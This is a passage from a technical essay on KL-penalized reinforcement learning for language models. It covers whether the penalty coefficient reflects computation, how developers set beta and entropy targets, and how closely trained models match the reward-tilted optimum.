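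A developer can avoid the overshoot by stopping after the right number of rounds, which is the step penalty divided by the target penalty. In the example, the overshooting model has moved about 2.3 nats from the original reference, nine times as far as the target, but it needs only one draw per answer. Sampling the target from the original reference takes 4.2 draws per answer. Each round increases the divergence from the original reference and reduces the computation left for run time.

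### What limits amortization

Someone still has to find the good outputs before a network can learn them. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies how much of this search is unavoidable under the KL-penalized objective. It counts the learner's requests for samples from the reference model or modified versions of it, and its requests for the rewards of samples it has drawn.

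In the worst case, a single hidden reply earns the high reward and the reference model almost never produces it. The learner can guess how to modify the model, which is hopeless when there are many possible directions, or keep sampling until the reply turns up. The number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the coverage coefficient, the highest ratio of a reply's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference. The proof covers a simple class of models in which only a final layer changes, and real problems may be easier.

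The coverage coefficient can be very large even when the KL divergence is small. Adding the rare response D to the three-response example raised the optimum's divergence to only 0.35 nats, but it raised the highest density ratio to about 12,400. A developer who estimated the training effort from the divergence would be off by a factor of thousands.

The number of reward requests need not grow in this way. The algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose draws many replies from the reference and requests scores only for those that differ in a new way from the ones already scored. The model therefore generates many replies, but people or proof checkers judge few of them. The resulting policy also can't answer in a single network pass, because it has to filter draws from the reference at run time, up to roughly as many per answer as the coverage coefficient. Foster and colleagues prove that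 algorithms that explore only with policies from the trainable class, and return one, can't both run fast and request few rewards in the worst case. Amortizing the filtering into a network works when the network can represent the target policy and training can find it, and neither is certain.

Two tasks can have the same divergence but require very different amounts of computation. Suppose the right reply in one task is always the same ten-digit code, while in the other the prompt gives the product of two ten-digit primes and the right reply is the smaller prime. If the reference guesses ten-digit numbers at random, the divergence of always giving the right reply is about 23 nats in both tasks. A network can memorize the code and produce it with no extra computation. It can't memorize answers for primes it hasn't seen, so it has to work out each one, perhaps in a long reasoning trace.

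Foster and colleagues also find that, under further assumptions about what the model can represent, exploring token by token can replace the density ratio of the whole reply with that of a single token. If the hidden reply has ten tokens, each with a reference probability of 1%, finding it by drawing whole replies takes about 10²⁰ draws, while the corresponding factor for a single token is 100. A policy that always gives this reply has a divergence of 46 nats from the reference whichever method finds it.

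### Long replies with little divergence

Language models do most of their run-time computation in forward passes, with one complete pass through the network for each new token. The KL divergence of a reply is the sum of the average divergences of its tokens. A thousand tokens at 0.01 nats each and a hundred tokens at 0.1 nats each both total 10 nats, so the two replies incur the same penalty, but the longer one takes ten times as many forward passes. A model that exactly copies its reference incurs no penalty, however long its replies are.

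The length of a reply is part of the distribution, so the KL term penalizes replies that are shorter than the reference's as well as longer ones. Suppose the reference ends its reply after any given token with probability 1/1,000, and so writes 1,000 tokens on average. A policy that ends with probability 1/100, and otherwise chooses words in the same way, writes 100 tokens on average and diverges from the reference by 1.4 nats. The KL term penalizes this policy even though it uses 90% less computation. If the reference instead averages 100 tokens and the policy 1,000, the divergence is 6.7 nats. Because the term discourages any change in length, a developer who wants shorter replies has to penalize tokens separately.

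### Networks built on the bounded-rational objective

The claim that greater divergence takes more computation would be better supported if a network trained on the theory's own objective turned out to compute less. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*, Leibfried and Braun (2016) trained networks on this objective to recognize handwritten digits. They treat the image as the situation and the network's answer as the choice. The penalty measures how far the network's answer to an image diverges from its average answer over all images, which serves as the reference. Averaged over images, this divergence is the mutual information between image and answer, or how much knowing one reveals about the other.

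Leibfried and Braun tried the penalty on the network's final answer and, separately, on each neuron's activity compared with that neuron's average. The networks had two hidden layers of 529 to 4,096 units each. With the penalty on the final answer, equivalent to β = 0.25 here, the smallest network misread 1.23% of the test images and the largest 1.11%. With the penalty on each neuron, the largest misread 1.26%, compared with 1.43% for a network of the same size without a penalty. These results were competitive with other ways of preventing overfitting at the time. They chose the coefficients partly by using the test images, although only with the smallest network.

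The penalty worked as a regularizer in the experiments, as the paper describes, but it didn't reduce the networks' computation. The largest network has about 20 million weights and the smallest about 0.7 million, so the largest does nearly 30 times as much arithmetic per image, even though both have the same penalty on the same objective. A classifier that always names the right digit needs log 10, or about 2.3 nats, of mutual information, whatever its size.

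The objective does limit something real, the amount of information that passes from input to output. Leibfried and Braun model the decision-maker as a communication channel with a limited transmission rate. If a robot's camera sent its pictures to the motors over a radio link that carried one nat per decision, no policy could have a mutual information above one nat, and the KL term would represent the link's capacity. The penalty could also represent a biological limit. In earlier work on a single spiking neuron, which they build on, it keeps the neuron's firing close to its average rate and stops its connections from growing without limit, which could save a brain energy and material. On a computer, though, multiplying by a small weight normally takes as long as multiplying by a large one.

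A language model has no limited-capacity channel between the prompt and the reply, since the network has the whole prompt available at every token. Its usual KL penalty doesn't limit mutual information either, because it measures divergence from a fixed earlier model rather than from the policy's own average. If a model learned to open every reply with the same ten-digit code, the code would add 23 nats per reply to the usual penalty but nothing to Leibfried and Braun's, because it is the same whatever the prompt.

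### Training effort and memory

With run-time computation ruled out, training effort is the most natural candidate for what KL measures, and there is some evidence for it. In repeated best-of-2 training, each round doubles n, and the bound on the divergence soon rises by about 0.69 nats per round, so effort counted in rounds is roughly proportional to nats. Sessa and colleagues found that Gemma 7B's divergence rose linearly during J-BOND training. Leibfried and Braun similarly expect a large penalty to make learning converge quickly, because the policy starts near its average and doesn't have to change much.

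But the number of nats gained per training step depends on the developer's settings. Sessa and colleagues compared two J-BOND runs on Gemma 7B, one that replaced the reference with the current model every 50 steps and one that blended a little of the current model into the reference at each step. The reward rose at the same rate in both, but the blended run diverged much less. When they trained the same model with ordinary KL-penalized reinforcement learning, with β ranging from 0.001 to 1, larger penalties gave lower divergence and lower reward. A converged run also keeps using computation at a constant divergence until the developer stops it. An outsider can therefore infer little from the final divergence about how much computation the training used.

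Ortega presents his fine-tuning procedure as a way to optimize an agent for "memory efficiency", and the mutual-information version does fit memory better than computation, since a rule that ignores the prompt incurs no penalty. Still, two systems with the same mutual information can need very different amounts of memory. For example, one system might answer each of a million customers with the last digit of their account number, while another looks up a digit assigned to each customer at random. If all ten digits are equally common, both systems have a mutual information of 2.3 nats, but the first needs a single line of code and the second needs a table with a million entries.

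## How penalty coefficients and temperatures are chosen in practice

In practice, developers choose β, or choose a target that determines it, and most have explained how. If β measured how scarce computation is, the hardware and the time allowed for each decision would determine its value.

### Soft actor-critic's automatic temperature

Soft actor-critic originally needed a hand-tuned β for every task because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the agent improves. In a later version (2018), Haarnoja and colleagues had the algorithm adjust β itself. The developer sets a target entropy, and the agent maximizes reward while keeping its average entropy at or above the target. The algorithm raises β when the policy's entropy falls below the target and lowers it when the entropy rises above the target.

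The usual entropy target is −1 nat for each dimension of the action, such as each joint of a robot. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and a uniform choice from an interval 0.37 wide has an entropy of −1 nat. Joint commands usually range from −1 to 1, so the target makes each command about as random as a uniform choice from a fifth of its range. A robot with six joints gets a target of −6 nats regardless of which processor controls it.

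Haarnoja and colleagues also remove the randomness when they evaluate the trained agent, by using the mean of its learned distribution instead of sampling from it, which often improves its score. If the agent acted randomly because it lacked the time to compute a better action, it couldn't simply stop doing so. A single fixed action in a continuous range also has infinite KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so if the divergence measured computation, choosing that action would require an infinite amount. The network does slightly less computation in this case, because it skips the random draw.

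### Entropy bonuses that shrink during training

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned with an entropy bonus that OpenAI reduced during training. Randomness helps an agent try new things early on, but makes it lose games later.

Dota 2 imposes a real limit on thinking time. The game runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it had to make about seven decisions a second. That limit stayed the same while the coefficient fell. OpenAI chose the schedule, so the falling coefficient doesn't measure how much effort thinking took, even if practice reduced that effort, as it does for people.

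### The adaptive KL controller

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and let β vary. After each measurement, their controller computes

e = (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

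β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

In one experiment the target was 8 nats for a continuation of 24 tokens. Starting from β = 0.1, a single step gives:

| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | After the limit | New β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.0980 |
| 7.6 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.0995 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1000 |
| 8.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1005 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.1020 |

β can change by at most 2% per step, so doubling it takes 35 steps. If the policy drifts too far, the penalty slowly tightens until the policy comes back.

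Ziegler and colleagues found that greater divergence from the reference model brought more reward but less natural text. They also used a lower temperature to sharpen the reference model's distribution and improve the quality of its samples. They based neither the divergence nor the temperature on how long the model took to generate text.

Lambert's *Lecture 10* traces adaptive controllers to the original PPO paper, which doubled or halved the penalty coefficient β to keep the KL divergence near a target. Developers have since returned to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, dropped the KL term. The popular training library TRL removed its adaptive controller in a rewrite.

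### Fixed coefficients and the quality of the reward model

With a fixed β, developers typically try several values and keep the one that gives the best model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, compared values of β using human ratings of the resulting answers. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results.

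The best value also depends on the model that assigns the rewards. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared a reward model with 13 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. With the smaller one, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank. With the larger one, performance held up better and was higher at a small β than the smaller reward model allowed. The paper attributes this to larger reward models being less prone to overoptimization, so the policy can safely be optimized further against them. This fits the mild-optimization reading well, because the coefficient depends on how far developers can trust the reward model, which doesn't run when a user talks to the finished system.

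The choice of β also depends on the evaluation. A small β lowered scores less on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing harder against them also raised GPT-4's ratings.

### Reasoning models without the penalty

Developers often train reasoning models with rewards from a program that checks whether the final answer is correct, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL term in this setting. The paper's brief explanation is that RLHF is meant to align a model without moving it far from where it started, but a model that learns to write long reasoning traces can move very far, so the restriction "is not necessary".

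DAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a hard high-school mathematics competition, to 50%, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The paper lists the gains from five other changes but doesn't test removing the KL term separately. So the result shows that a model can reason well without the penalty, but not that removing it helped.

DAPO still needed a way to keep the model exploring, because in plain GRPO entropy fell quickly and the model's answers to the same question became nearly identical. GRPO limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, usually to 1.2 times its old value. A token with probability 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 has effectively no limit. DAPO raised the factor to 1.28, which let rare tokens gain more probability per update and kept entropy higher.

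Among later recipes, DeepSeek-R1 used a fixed β of 0.001. Lambert reports that GLM-5 removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement" and that Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither the penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues tested a small penalty. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

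Developers of agents now worry more about the divergence between two copies of the model. In large-scale training, one copy generates text while another learns from it, and delays and differences in numerical precision can make them drift apart. In TMax, instability increased when the agent took more than ten turns and was absent below five. Several recipes therefore ignore tokens on which the two copies differ too much. DPPO, for example, estimates the divergence between the copies directly and drops the affected tokens from the update. Like any limit whose reference moves with the policy, this steadies training but doesn't cap how far the policy drifts overall.

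### Experiments with larger and smaller coefficients

In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems, comparing GRPO at β = 0.001 and at β = 0.04, once the default in TRL. The larger penalty delayed the collapse that ends many long runs, but accuracy was substantially lower. They also ran a version of DAPO with no KL term. On Qwen3-1.7B, its accuracy averaged 60.7% across the test questions, compared with 54.1% for GRPO at β = 0.001. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the averages were 49.6% and 48.4%. DAPO also changes the limit on updates, so the KL term may account for only part of these gaps.

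Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested whether a penalty could prevent a decline in test accuracy during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until just before the decline began, when the model scored 37.1% on AIME 2024. They then continued from that point with penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, using the best checkpoint as the reference. At 0.1 and below, the penalty only postponed the decline. At 1, the model stayed stable but stopped improving. With the original model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly.

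The rewards in this experiment were correct, so the penalty wasn't protecting against a bad reward model. Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the KL divergence, which penalizes the policy for producing outputs the reference wouldn't, but hardly at all for losing good solutions the reference would have found. Their alternative adds a correct answer from the reference to each group of training samples and changes the training objective. It reached 43.0% but required about 25% more sampling during training.

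The effect of a given β also depends on how the code implements the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of estimating the divergence from samples. The plain estimate is −log r and the alternative is r − 1 − log r, where r = π_ref/π for each token. Both have the same average, because r averages 1 over the policy's own samples, but the second varies less. Developers can subtract either estimate from the reward, or add it to the training loss and differentiate it directly.

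| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| −log r | Stable, best results | Unstable in many runs |
| r − 1 − log r | Partial or complete collapse | Stable, but worse results |

The plain estimate of the penalty has no effect on average when it is put directly in the loss. It depends on the weights only through log π, and the average gradient of log π over the policy's own samples is Σ π · ∇log π = Σ ∇π = 0, since probabilities always sum to one. Whether β is 0.05 or 1, the term adds noise but, on average, no penalty.

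Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with coefficients between 0.05 and 1. Smaller coefficients gave better results in both stable arrangements. With β fixed at 0.05, switching from the other stable arrangement to the plain estimate in the reward gave average relative improvements of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

GRPO divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, which changes the size of the KL penalty relative to the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half of sixteen answers are correct and 0.24 when only one is. Measured in the original reward, the penalty per nat is then about half as large on the harder question, for reasons unrelated to the model's computation.

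### Entropy as something training uses up

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple relation between a model's performance R and its entropy H during training:

R = b − a · exp(H)

Here a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and data. Performance rises by about 0.47a as entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.3 nats, and by another 0.35a as it falls from 0.3 to zero. Performance can't rise above b − a, so a model whose entropy reaches zero early in training stops improving then. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30, and names two remedies from Cui and colleagues that limit how much training updates the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy.

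This is a kind of resource limit, but the resource is the variety of answers the model can still learn from. The relation also doesn't always hold. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that entropy is an unreliable guide to performance on most benchmarks.

Researchers disagree on whether an entropy bonus helps. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared coefficients of 0.001 and 0.005 and found that the larger one was better at preventing entropy collapse and gave better test results. Lu and colleagues, citing Cui and colleagues, say that such bonuses bring language models no notable gains. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), earlier work found that sampling at a higher temperature postpones collapse but doesn't prevent it.

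### The capacity reply

A defender of the computational reading can accept all of this and reply that β was never supposed to be the fixed quantity. Suppose the agent has a capacity of C nats and solves

maximize E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ C

The solution is the reward-tilted reference, with β set so that the divergence equals C (or with β near zero if the limit is too loose to matter). There, a small change in the policy leaves E[r] − β · KL unchanged to first order, so β is the rate at which expected reward rises with capacity, in reward per nat. In the three-response example, β is 1 at a capacity of 0.25 nats and 0.5 at 1.11 nats. Doubling every reward at the same capacity doubles β.

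A fixed limit on divergence explains why the penalty coefficient β varies between tasks, reward scales and stages of training even if the agent's limits never change. Ziegler and colleagues' controller adjusts β to keep the divergence at a fixed level. Soft actor-critic's automatic temperature works the same way, but with a target entropy. With commands between −1 and 1, a target entropy of −1 per joint is equivalent to limiting divergence from uniform to log 2 + 1 ≈ 1.69 nats per joint, or about 10 nats for a six-joint robot.

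But the same question then applies to C instead of β. Soft actor-critic's target is based on the number of joints, so a robot with twelve joints gets twice the capacity of one with six, even if they have the same processor and the same time to act. Ziegler and colleagues introduced their controller to make runs comparable, and they set its target by trading off reward against how natural the text was. In the other cases, developers judged the penalty by the quality of the reward model or by whether training stayed stable.

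The penalties used to train reasoning models don't consistently match the models' computational limits. The defender can point out that these models spend far more computation on each answer than earlier chatbots did, and that developers removed the penalty for many of them, as the theory would predict for an agent with more resources. But DAPO's model had a β of zero despite a real limit of 20,480 tokens on what it could write. Lu and colleagues also used no penalty for their main method on models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, two of which could write at most 3,072 tokens in training. DeepSeek-R1, a vastly larger model that writes long reasoning traces, kept a penalty. If β reflected computation, the small models should have had a larger β than DeepSeek-R1.

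### Evidence that would point to a resource limit

The clearest test of whether the KL target reflects computational limits would vary only the run-time budget. Developers could train one model for answers of up to 1,000 tokens and another for up to 10,000, using the same reward, and tune the KL target separately for each. If the larger budget consistently favored a larger target, and the ratio between the two targets stayed the same with a different reward model, the target would reflect something about computation.

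Best-of-n sampling already behaves this way, because the number of samples an operator has the compute to draw caps the divergence whatever the reward. No controller has to enforce this limit, and the operator can raise it without retraining by buying more hardware.

A trained network would show a similar limit if its divergence stopped at the same level without the penalty, across different rewards and random seeds. Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B with β = 0, in which the divergence rises and then wanders while the reward climbs. A plateau in a single run isn't enough to show a capacity limit, because a policy also stops moving when it has little reward left to gain. Modest drift isn't enough either. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the original model even without a penalty, because it learns from the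 model's own samples.

If the KL penalty modeled a limit on computation, its coefficient should also be the same at every token. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) instead weights the penalty at each token by how certain the pretrained model was, so the new policy can explore more freely where the pretrained model was unsure. This worked better than the standard penalty in tests on adding long numbers. Every token takes the same forward pass, so the weights reflect how far to trust the pretrained model rather than differences in computation.

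Hardware does affect the penalty in asynchronous training, where developers train the model on text written by its older versions to keep their processors busy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an arithmetic game at three levels of delay. Training was unstable without a KL term but stable with β = 0.005 in either of the two sound arrangements. A developer with a faster cluster might shorten the delay and drop the penalty, but the limit is in the training cluster, not the finished model.

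## Whether fine-tuned language models match the reward-tilted reference

All three readings predict a system's behavior from the exact optimum π\*, which a trained language model only approximates. If trained models are far from π\*, β and the reference predict their behavior poorly, whatever the penalty represents.

### What the optimum predicts

Dividing one output's probability under π\* by another's cancels Z and leaves

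log[π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

Training should therefore change the odds between two outputs only if their rewards differ. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to find the β at which a better but rarer output y₂ overtakes a worse but more common y₁:

β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

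In the three-response example, B overtakes A when β falls to 0.97, and C becomes the most likely answer below 0.62.

An output with the highest reward can't become less likely than it was under the reference. Other outputs can become much less likely, but none drops to zero probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked these predictions on a policy that picks one of 100 options. Two groups of good options had rewards of 0.75 and 1, with reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95, so the policy should switch from the more common group to the higher-reward group when β falls below about 0.13. After training, it preferred the more common group at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward group at β = 0.10. In a simulation with equal rewards, the more common of two correct options remained 15 times as likely as the other.

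This is the easiest case, because the policy has a separate adjustable number for every option. Training can't adjust a language model's replies one at a time, since each weight affects a huge number of them.

### Measuring the distance to the target

The identity J(π) = β[log Z − KL(π‖π\*)] gives the distance from a trained model to the target:

KL(π‖π\*) = log Z − J(π)/β

Developers can estimate J from the model's own replies, but Z is harder to estimate because it is a sum over every possible reply. They could draw replies from the reference and average exp(r/β). This gives an unbiased estimate of Z, but its logarithm tends to be too low. With a single draw in the three-response example at β = 1, the estimate of log Z averages 0.35, but the true value is 0.56. The draws also tend to miss rare, high-reward outputs like D. Either error makes the trained model look closer to the target than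 it is.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) bound log Z from both sides in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The upper bound needs one exact sample from the target, which replaces one of the draws. In the example, one draw gives bounds of 0.35 and 0.81, and two draws give 0.43 and 0.71. The bounds approach the true value as the number of draws grows.

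For long texts this would take far too many draws, so Zhao and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which searches while the text is still unfinished. The procedure keeps K partial texts and repeats three steps:

1. Add a token to each text.
2. Weight each text using a learned "twist function", which estimates the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference might finish it.
3. Draw K texts from the current set in proportion to their weights, so that promising texts are copied and poor ones disappear.

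The product of the average weights estimates Z. For the upper bound, the exact sample is one of the K texts and is kept in every round.

They tested several training methods on three small tasks. In the first, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories had to write toxic ones. In the second, GPT-2 Medium had to write one-star reviews. In both, the target was the reference reweighted by a classifier's probability that the text was toxic or a one-star review, which is the same as using the log of that probability as the reward with β = 1. In the third, the story model had to write 15 tokens that led naturally into a given 10-token continuation.

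The table gives the KL divergence in both directions, in nats. KL(π‖π\*) is large when the model produces outputs that are very unlikely under the target, and KL(π\*‖π) is large when the model rarely produces outputs that are likely under the target.

| Method | Toxic stories: KL(π‖π\*) | KL(π\*‖π) | Reviews: KL(π‖π\*) | KL(π\*‖π) | Gap filling: KL(π‖π\*) | KL(π\*‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
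| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| Reference steered by twist functions | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |

PPO here maximizes the usual KL-penalized objective, which is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖π\*). On the toxic stories it did this better than the other methods, and its penalized score was 0.98 below the maximum, a fairly good match for a whole story opening. But on gap filling, PPO was 19 nats from the target, or about 1.3 nats per token. Distributional policy gradient, which minimizes KL(π\*‖π), came 6 nats closer even when measured by KL(π‖π\*).

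The gap-filling result therefore suggests that training failed, not that a network couldn't represent the target. Distributional policy gradient could learn from exact samples of the target, which are easy to make for this task. If the reference model generates 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample from the target for the last 10. PPO trained only on its own samples, so it had little chance to learn good continuations that it never produced.

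These measurements cover small models and mostly mild targets, because the upper bound needs an exact sample, which rejection sampling must produce in a reasonable time. Zhao and colleagues also steered the story model towards a sharper version of the toxicity target, equivalent to β = 0.1, but they had no exact samples for it. Exact samples would be much harder still to get for production models, which write long replies and use coefficients of 0.001.

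### Targets that are already narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the loss of variety in reinforcement learning often follows from the objective itself. At β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward output by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. Unless two rewards are almost exactly equal, the output with the higher one gets nearly all the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that unlimited computation and perfect optimization wouldn't change this.

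If every correct answer earns a reward of 1, the correct answers keep their reference odds relative to one another at every β. A correct answer that is much less likely than the others under the reference therefore stays rare among them, even if the penalty is reduced.

To test this on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and rewarded it for either number in the right format. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only 1 or only 2. Most of those gave 1, which the original model favored.

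They then changed the reward so that the target gave equal probability to every good answer. Their method, MARA, adds β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)] to the reward of each good answer y, where z is the good answer with the highest reference probability. This cancels the effect of z's higher reference probability. In many MARA runs, the model gave 1 and 2 about equally often.

MARA succeeded with the same network and range of β, which is good evidence that the target matters and shows that the network could represent a balanced policy. But the narrow target can't explain every run. The odds of 1 against 2 under π\* are the same at every β, so π\* can't favor 1 in most runs and 2 in the others. The runs that settled on 2 must have missed their target. If the original model was three times as likely to answer 1 as 2, the runs that always answered 1 missed it too.

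On open-ended chat prompts the effect was smaller. Qwen3-1.7B trained with the two versions of MARA gave 4.1 and 4.6 distinct kinds of answer in ten replies, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the untrained model. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.25, and a measure of how much the replies differed in meaning didn't improve.

### Preference collapse

The reference's odds cause a different problem when people disagree. Reward models usually assume that the probability of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is

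exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

At β = 1, the odds under π\* are then people's odds multiplied by the reference's odds. Suppose 60% of people prefer a suggestion of tea to one of coffee, but the reference suggests coffee nine times as often as tea. The exact optimum then suggests tea only one time in seven. It matches people's preferences only if the reference suggests both equally often.

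*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". If the reference practically never gives an answer, neither does the optimum, however many people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference very often favored one reply almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

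They suspect that differences in length are part of the cause, because each extra token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below one. If a token costs 1 nat on average, a reply that is 50 tokens longer is e⁵⁰ times less likely. This weakens the case for collapse, because there are also far more long replies than short ones, and how often the minority opinion appears depends on the total probability of all the replies that express it. A reference might recommend tea half the time even though any particular long recommendation of tea is extremely unlikely.

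Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. This makes the reference uniform, and at β = 1 the optimum matches the reward model's preferences exactly. When they trained OPT-1.3B this way, it wrote gibberish, and its perplexity (roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step) rose to more than 2,300, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty.

The tilted form predicts this failure well. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. With a uniform reference, the meaningless strings get almost all the probability unless the reward model scores them extremely low. Xiao and colleagues fixed the problem by applying the entropy bonus only to text that is plausible under the reference.

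With the fix, the average divergence between Llama-2-7B's preferences and the reward model's was 1.57 nats, compared with 2.23 under the ordinary penalty. But a model that matched π\* perfectly could still diverge widely from the reward model, so the result doesn't show whether training reached the optimum.

### The filtered model

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, defends the target when a program scores answers as correct (1) or wrong (0). Without a KL term, every policy that is always correct earns the same reward. As β shrinks towards zero, the tilted reference approaches one of these policies, which he calls the filtered model. It is the reference with the wrong answers filtered out, like the curses in the dialogue system. Its divergence from the reference is log(1/p), where p is the reference's chance of being correct, and this is the smallest divergence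 of any policy that is always correct.

GX-Chen and colleagues agree with Dymetman about the mathematics but differ on whether the reference's distribution over correct answers is diverse enough to be worth keeping.

Dymetman is concerned that a network may be unable to represent the filtered model. To show how the objective ranks the alternatives, he uses an example with five outputs, the first three of which are correct. The reference gives the five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so it is correct half the time. He compares four candidate policies, which score as follows on J.

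| Candidate | Probabilities of the five outputs | Correct | KL from reference (nats) | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.05 | J at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Filtered model with 7% errors | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Mostly output 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |
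| Always output 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |

The filtered model scores highest at all three values of β. If the network can't represent it, the best of the other three policies depends on β. At β = 0.1 it is the varied policy that makes some errors. Below about 0.064 it is the policy that mostly gives output 3, and below about 0.019 it is the policy that always gives output 1, even though output 1 is the least likely correct answer under the reference. Once β is small enough, a small gain in correctness outweighs any loss of variety.

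The example only ranks fixed candidates. To see what training does, Dymetman used a toy language model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The reference is correct 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first. Because there are so few sequences, he could compute the objective and its gradient exactly.

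| β | Entropy (nats) | What the trained policy writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 37% of the time, with the rest spread over about 18 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 63%, 111 20%, 222 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 99.6% |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. Dymetman attributes the collapse to the policy's inability to represent the filtered model, and this explains part of the result. The policy has to determine the last token from the middle one, so a policy of this kind that is always correct can write at most three of the nine correct sequences.

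However, it doesn't explain the collapse from three sequences to one. A policy that copies the previous token can write 000, 111 and 222 in their reference proportions. This policy is always correct and is closer to the reference than one that writes only 000, so it scores higher on J at every β. The toy model could represent this policy and came close to it at β = 0.2. At smaller β, training ended at a policy that scores lower on J.

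Dymetman found that a policy that can see both earlier tokens, and can therefore represent the filtered model, also collapsed at small β, because the reward for being correct pulled it towards a single answer early in training. Starting training from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. Much of the lost variety in these experiments therefore comes from how training proceeds, and a developer could recover some of it by lowering β gradually.

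Like Huang and colleagues, Dymetman blames the direction of the KL divergence. He recommends minimizing the divergence from the filtered model to the policy instead. The best toy policy by this standard is 1.0 nat from the filtered model, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy. But it is correct only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference, so someone who needs one right answer would choose the collapsed policy.

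### Accuracy over many samples

Researchers often test a reasoning model by letting it try each question k times and counting the question as solved if any attempt is correct. Dymetman says that Yue and colleagues (2025) and Kruszewski and colleagues (2026), whose paper he co-wrote, are among those who found that reinforcement learning raises accuracy for a single attempt but lowers it for many attempts, sometimes below that of the model before training.

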